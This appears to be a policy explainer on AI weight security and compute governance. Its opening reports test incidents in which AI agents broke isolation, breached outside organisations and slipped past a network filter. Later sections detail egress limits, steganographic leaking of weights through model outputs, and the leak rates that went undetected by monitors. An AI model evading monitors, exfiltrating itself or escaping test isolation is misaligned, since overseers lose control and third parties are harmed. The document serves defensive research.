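METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

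In these incidents the attacker starts inside the laboratory, which is the reverse of the usual problem. RAND's 2024 report covers people who steal weights, but not a model that attacks from within. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect most defences against states to help against such a model too, since an isolated network is as hard to leave as to enter. However, their first draft has no measures designed specifically for one.

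OpenAI responded with pauses and tighter access:

- It suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.
- It stopped another training run after an agent got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. It then said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools.

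Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

Most of these changes control what a laboratory's models can do, but don't necessarily make the weights harder for a spy to copy. Protecting the weights depends more on isolated machines, vetted staff and secure buildings. Relying on a single network filter is also risky, since the September incident happened after OpenAI had already strengthened its controls.

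### Can AI help the defenders too?

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. On a smaller scale, language models helped researchers in the previous section's hardware study find a missing permission check in a published NVIDIA design.

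Defenders have an advantage in that they can examine source code that outsiders never see and run tests without having to hide. But finding a flaw is only useful if everyone installs the fix. RAND describes how a breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. AI that finds flaws quickly could make such delays more dangerous, because each published fix shows attackers where to look.

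No figures yet show whether attackers or defenders gain more. A laboratory that can update its own systems within hours is better placed than a supplier with old equipment at thousands of sites, so an attacker may choose to enter through the supplier.

### Monitoring devices are targets too

Compute governance adds equipment to data centres, and each addition gives attackers another way in. RAND's experts estimated that a state would have an over 80 percent chance of making progress through the equipment or services used by a company with basic security. A gateway that records traffic is an especially attractive target, because it handles prompts and answers after the data centre has decrypted them. An attacker who took control of it could read users' conversations and falsify records.

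Tracking software carries a similar risk, because one serious flaw in Fleet Intelligence could expose many companies at once. Lava's discovery of banned chips in China Telecom's network showed that outsiders can sometimes reach NVIDIA's monitoring software.

Developers could require approved suppliers, inspections and signed code for these tools, as for everything else in a secure area. But strong security can make verification harder. A chip on an isolated network cannot respond to a location check over the internet. Shielding and filtered power hide signals that an inspector might measure from outside the building, so the sensors would have to go inside. Under the draft SL5 standard, the developer's staff would have to constantly escort any inspector who came to check the sensors, unless the inspector held the highest clearance, which the developer would grant.

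## How can the theft of model weights be slowed and noticed?

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte in 16-bit format. A thief who has hacked the server still has to get that terabyte out of the building, and has to send it over the network if guards stop people from carrying disks out.

A server that answers customers sends data out all day, so its owner cannot cut the connection but can cap how much data leaves the data centre. This is called **egress limiting**, and it works however the attacker got in. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes a physical limit of this kind the last barrier. Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

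### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing that by the outgoing rate gives the shortest time in which a thief could send it.

| Outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Slowing a theft is most useful if somebody is looking for the thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model detection as a fixed chance of discovery each day. If that chance were 1 percent, a thief who needed 93 days would stay unnoticed 39 percent of the time, and one who needed 9.3 days, 91 percent of the time. A theft that takes years may also deliver a model that is already out of date.

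But the limit has to leave room for customers' traffic, which can be heavy. The data centre with 100,000 GPUs in the earlier gateway example sends 40 gigabytes a second, so a limit set at that level would let a terabyte out in 25 seconds. Most of this traffic is formatting. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 needs only 17 bits, so sending just the tokens would cut the total to 3.4 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would still get a terabyte out in 39 minutes.

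In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful that upload limits could protect the most advanced models. A developer that wants the most capable model for its money trains on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If it expected customers to use vastly more tokens than it trained on, it would do better to spend more on training first. Many of the customers' tokens would also be prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. He concluded that a leading model's lifetime output might be similar in size to its weights, and probably no more than a few orders of magnitude larger.

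The gateway example is at the unfavourable end of that range. Running at full speed for a year, its 100,000 GPUs would send out about 13,000 times as much data as a one-terabyte model contains, even without formatting. Greenblatt himself gave only a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

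Limits on outgoing data are much better suited to some sites than others, such as data centres used only for training, which have no customers to answer. Greenblatt also suggests putting researchers in a building next to the model's servers, so that the data from their heavy use of it stays inside the outer boundary.

### Making the answers smaller

A provider can set a tighter limit if it compresses its answers. Greenblatt proposes dividing the service between an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company could afford to lose:

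1. The outer data centre sends the customer's prompt inwards.
2. The valuable model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer using the weaker model's predictions, and sends out the result.
4. The outer data centre uses the same predictions to restore the text, and sends it to the customer.

The saving comes from words that the weaker model can predict. A method called arithmetic coding encodes a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the weaker model gave it. A token it considered 50 percent likely takes 1 bit, and one it considered 99 percent likely takes about 0.015 bits.

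Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed answers from real conversations to 18 percent of their original size, using a 7-billion-parameter model to both compress and decompress them. Add-ons trained for particular topics reduced this to about 10 percent. On competition mathematics problems, asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression brought the size below 4 percent. At 10 percent, the data centre in the example would need 340 megabits a second to send its answers, and a thief using all of that capacity would need 6.5 hours to copy out the weights. Compression therefore helps, but a very busy service would still need another defence.

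The most extreme version sends out only ten bits per answer. A small model outside attempts a problem, sends a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it using the replies. With Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one, Haiku then solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test.

These figures overstate what ten bits can convey, because Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it recovered 19 percent alone and 23 percent with Opus's replies. Opus had also been given the correct solutions before it replied. Both sides must also calculate exactly the same predictions, since a small rounding difference can garble the rest of a compressed answer.

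### Making the weights smaller

Thieves can use compression too. Companies already compress models to make them run faster, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than ten times, and after retraining it lost less than two percentage points on a general knowledge test.

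A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at roughly tenfold compression, though it also received far less retraining. The researchers suspect that larger models can withstand more compression, but they did not fully test this. A company would still be prudent to base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of a model, not the size of the file on its servers. Tenfold compression would reduce the 93 days in the table to about nine.

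Brown and colleagues also trained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder.

### Re-running a sample of the answers

Instead of sending one large, conspicuous file, a thief who controls the server that generates the model's answers could hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, a practice called **steganography**. Karvonen proposed an early defence in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), which flags text that a second language model rates as improbable. This can catch crude attempts, but a capable attacker can hide messages in text that reads naturally.

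In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking the answers against the model itself, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*:

1. A gateway records every prompt and answer, with the random seed used to generate the answer.
2. A separate, trusted server selects some of the records at random.
3. It re-runs the model with the same seed and scores how plausible each token is, using the Token-DiFR method described earlier.
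4. Security staff investigate answers that deviate too far from the re-run.

With the seed fixed, an honest server's output is almost fully determined. The exceptions are close calls, where rounding can change which token is chosen, so data can be hidden only in those tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of tokens are close calls. If each close call had two acceptable tokens, it could carry one bit, and the answers could leak an average of 0.02 bits per token.

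They tested the method on four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that the attacker exploits every token the check would accept.

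The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives the rate as below 1 percent of tokens, but its introduction gives 0.01 percent. An honest 500-token answer would contain about five wrongly flagged tokens at 1 percent, while only one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01 percent.

Checking answers for hidden data takes little computing, because the company can check a small random sample. If 1 percent of answers carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the company would have to check 12,460 answers. A service that sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million of them, of which 12,460 is 0.0025 percent.

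The larger expense is a second system that the attacker has not compromised. The checking server must check and report accurately, the records must be complete, and the sample must be unpredictable. The attacker also must not be able to choose the random seeds, because that choice could encode a message.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any single answer to trigger an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold makes false alarms more likely, and a monitor that checks enough honest answers will eventually find one that looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence from many answers while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long.

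Their method resembles a bet against the server's honesty. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference from the re-run, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before seeing the answer.

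Suppose *q* is 10 percent and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half the answers were suspicious, the score would typically pass 200 after about a dozen answers.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, so an honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever setting off the alarm. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that they have underestimated *q*, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1 percent. The real monitor averages seven such scores, because small differences are common in honest answers and large ones are rare.

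They tested it on four models with two kinds of simulated attacker, only one of which knew the random seed. Hidden data is much harder to distinguish from rounding differences when the attacker knows the seed. The last two columns show the highest leak rate tested for that attacker.

| Model | Honest tokens that differed | Honest answers with a difference | Median answers before alarm, seed unknown | Leak rate, seed known (bits per token) | Caught within 250 answers, seed known |
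|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack by someone who did not know the seed and raised no false alarms in the honest runs. The detection rate is a strong reason to keep the seed away from the machine that writes the answers. Attacks by someone who knew the seed were harder to detect on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the outputs of these models differed more often from their re-runs even without an attack. Slower leaks were also harder to catch. At 0.018 bits per token, the monitor caught the attack on Llama-3.2-3B only 46 percent of the time.

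Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a simple version of the 2025 method that raised an alarm at the first token it graded "dangerous". This version missed every attack by someone without the seed, yet raised an alarm in at least 98 percent of honest runs. Rinberg and colleagues had not settled how to combine scores over time, and the result shows that their token grades need a better rule for raising alarms.

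The 1 percent limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay as they were during calibration. A software update or a new group of customers could require fresh measurements, taken while the server is known to be honest. The experiments were also small. Each percentage comes from 1,000 sequences drawn repeatedly from the same 250 answers, and the server handled one request at a time, unlike a busy commercial service.

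### What 0.03 bits per token can carry

At the 0.03 bits per token that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a terabyte would take

8 × 10¹² / 0.03 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A server with eight GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would need more than 500 years to leak the weights. But an attacker who controlled all 100,000 GPUs in the gateway example would need only about 15 days, or less if the weights were compressed. A company therefore also needs to stop one break-in from spreading to all its servers.

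The same rate gives almost no protection to a small secret. A 256-bit encryption key could be leaked in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. The monitor may also catch the attack too late, since for three of the four models the attacker without the seed could in theory have sent more than 256 bits before the typical alarm. This matters for weights too, because a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to read them.

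### Thefts by other routes

Output checks cover only the answers that a server sends to customers. They do nothing about a disk carried out of the building, a copy on a developer's machine, or signals hidden in the timing of messages. They cannot stop a customer from training another model on genuine answers, because those answers would pass the checks.

Greenblatt notes that an attacker who has taken over a data centre could run the model there, without the company's monitoring and without removing the weights. He thinks this would probably do much less harm than losing the weights, though it could still cause serious problems. He guesses that a company could make it hard for the attacker to continue undetected.

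After a theft, the owner can try to trace where the stolen weights came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model. Such a label could record when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on an A100, and it survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it.

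## How long will control of chips remain an effective lever?

Compute governance assumes that the most capable AI needs large amounts of compute, so whoever controls the chips controls the models. Stolen weights are one exception, because a thief gets the model without having to train it. Control of chips could also become less effective as developers learn to train with less compute, spread training over many sites and improve models in ways that a count of training compute doesn't include. It would become even less effective if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

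### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, though some of that fall comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors estimated that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. Their estimate used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a fall of about threefold a year, but for running models rather than training them. It tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

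*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Models from the same family share a training method but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Within three families, a model's score rose by an average of 0.168 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of its compute. Among leading models, the score at equal compute rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much. The estimate depends heavily on the 0.168, and the three families taken separately give ranges that run from no progress to 50-fold a year.

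MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute that other developers need to match an existing capability is falling. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. These figures include post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant or a better reasoner. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

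Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions one such result of 30,000-fold a year. It also criticises the statistical estimates, which can assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. It gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

### What a fixed threshold misses after three years

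California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much compute would produce an equally capable model three years later. The last column shows how long a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need to wait to match the leader's current model.

| Yearly fall | Source | FLOP needed after three years | Wait with a hundredth of the compute |
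|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

It would take the 16,000 chips from the first section about 181 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, about 590 of the same chips could do an equivalent job in the same time if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, and 74 could if it were sixfold. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or a little over fourfold in three years. If chips keep improving at that rate, the job would take only about 140 new chips in the first case and 17 in the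 second.

At 60-fold, just one of the old chips could do the job in about two weeks. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the highest rate cannot last for three years or does not hold at this scale.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages imply. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with the transformers that language models use today. This change helps more in larger training runs. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at larger scales, the largest developers would benefit most from progress, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

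To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower its compute threshold every year. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either cover more and more compute over time or cover a lot from the start. Such monitoring would soon affect universities and ordinary businesses. Erben and co-authors, cited by Ansari, instead recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. A higher threshold would keep the rules focused on the leading developers rather than on a fixed capability. The EU's AI Act allows the threshold to be updated but contains no formula for doing so.

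### Training over distant sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a training run normally exchange updates several times a second, so developers keep them close together. Newer methods require far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes.

AI companies are interested in spreading training across distant sites because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Such a run would still be noticed, because each site would be enormous. To cover it, a rule would only need to apply to the total compute at a company's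 linked sites.

Volunteers and start-ups train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that belong to many people. The table compares three of these models with two from large companies. The compute figures for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B come from the formula in the first section, and the figure for GPT-5 is an Epoch AI estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Where it trained |
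|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Over the internet, approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Over the internet, open to anyone |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Over the internet, open to anyone |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Data centre |
| GPT-5 | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Data centre |

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was the largest published run of this kind when Rahman (2026) reviewed the field in May in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* A July opinion article in Fair Observer, *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, still gave 72 billion parameters as the record. GPT-5 used nearly 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the newest models may have used more. Covenant-72B's training compute was also about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports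 that the model competes with models of similar size trained in data centres, but the comparison does not control for differences in training data and methods, and one of the models that Covenant-72B matched, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

The gap is large, but algorithmic progress could make it matter less. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, then in three years a training run slightly smaller than Covenant-72B's would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

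According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained the model Pluralis-8B in 40 days at 63 percent of the efficiency of a run on centralised H100s. Each held only part of the model, so nobody had all the weights. Such a project is hard to stop because it has no operator whom a regulator could order to shut it down, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls the "no off-switch" problem. The paper also says it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs.

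Efficiency falls as more sites take part, because their copies of the model diverge between merges. Rahman's simulations nevertheless suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every current training threshold using clusters too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule. The simulations extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman thinks the extra cost is currently too high to attract developers, though regulation could change that.

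Rules aimed at single large clusters would miss a training run scattered across smaller ones. The revoked American executive order required reports only on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Rahman recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A registry is especially useful because a scattered run needs more chips in total than a concentrated one. Monitoring internet traffic would probably achieve little, since most of it is encrypted.

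### What a count of training compute leaves out

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four loopholes in training thresholds, which Ansari summarises:

- **Fine-tuning** gives an existing model new skills, typically for less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. So many people do it that regulators could not realistically track them all.
- **Model reuse** passes on what one model has learned to another. In distillation, the main example, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI mentions an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute.
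- **Model expansion** adds parameters to a model that its developer first trained below the threshold.
- **Inference** can improve results after training ends, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem several times and choose the best answer.

A regulator could close part of the second loophole by counting the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. This requires records of where each model's training data came from, and outsiders may have collected the larger model's answers without its developer knowing. Inference compute is harder to include because a developer cannot know in advance how long users will let the model work.

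Developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 newsletter reporting that final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development. A threshold that covers only the final run therefore leaves out most of this spending.

Open models widen these gaps, because anyone who downloads one gets the benefit of its training compute without needing the chips used to train it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The real lag may be longer than benchmarks indicate, since developers can tune models to do well on tests. But even a lag of a year would be short compared with the time it takes to write a regulation or design a chip.

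Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that smaller open models can run on consumer hardware and may fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with very little further training. The European Commission's guidelines place obligations only on those who modify a model significantly, so the changes that matter most for safety may not be covered.

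### Chinese chips and the closing window

Export controls and chip mechanisms both depend on advanced chips coming from a few companies. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, and the assessments that Ansari cites differ on its progress. Shrivastava describes China's chip manufacturing as "generations behind" in areas such as the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Belfield thinks self-sufficiency is years or even decades away, but Cheung reports that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

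These views are partly compatible, because a country can design a good chip and still struggle to make it in large numbers. According to Rahman's hardware data, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of the 16-bit speed of an H100, for a similar price. Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if the factories can supply enough. According to figures in Gomes, China had about 15 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025 and the United States about three quarters. China's share includes imported and smuggled chips, so it is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce.

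Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that changes to American export rules could also reduce the performance advantage of controlled NVIDIA chips over uncontrolled ones from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. However, Ansari describes a model by Yoon and co-authors in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival state to develop its own chips faster.

Ansari argues that time is running out to build mechanisms into chips. Governments can require them only while they have power over the companies that make advanced chips, and the most demanding mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. If Huawei's chips became a good substitute before then, buyers who disliked the mechanisms could switch. China could still agree by treaty to put the mechanisms in its own chips, but the United States and its allies could no longer impose them through the supply chain.

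The argument doesn't establish a firm deadline, since nobody knows when Chinese production will catch up. It is strongest for off-switches and on-chip meters, because inspections and registries can start with existing chips.

### What control of chips can still achieve

The largest training runs are growing even as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that frontier training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from 2010 to 2024. Leading developers can use the better methods on more chips, so they should stay ahead of those with less compute. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known run, would still identify them, but it would miss a smaller developer that reached a dangerous capability a few years later.

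This reply also depends on continued growth in training compute. According to the same study, moving data between chips will limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 300 times the estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI observes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If developers keep finding improvements elsewhere, even a relative threshold will become a poorer guide to which models are most capable.

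Another reply is that a model needs many chips to have a wide effect, however its developer trained it. According to Rahman, the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of its training compute. A company that distilled its model, or trained it across hundreds of small sites, would still need large data centres to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI researchers. It would need even more chips if the model reasoned for longer. This answers much of the concern about inference, distillation and distributed training, if regulators monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them. The argument doesn't apply to a small group that needs only one copy, since ten or so chips can hold even a very large model.

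Delay is also valuable even if others eventually catch up. At the rates in the table, a hundredfold advantage in compute delays them by one to four years. Governments and companies could use that time to repair software, prepare defences against biological attacks or negotiate an agreement, with the help of better models than attackers have. Using the delay this way is the best response to the spread of chipmaking, which export controls may slow but probably cannot prevent.

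Defenders lose those years if someone with a large cluster publishes a comparable model. If that happens after the lag of about four months that Epoch AI estimated, they would have little time to prepare. Chip controls can limit who trains such a model and how many copies a user can run, but they cannot stop a small group from downloading and fine-tuning it once the weights are public.
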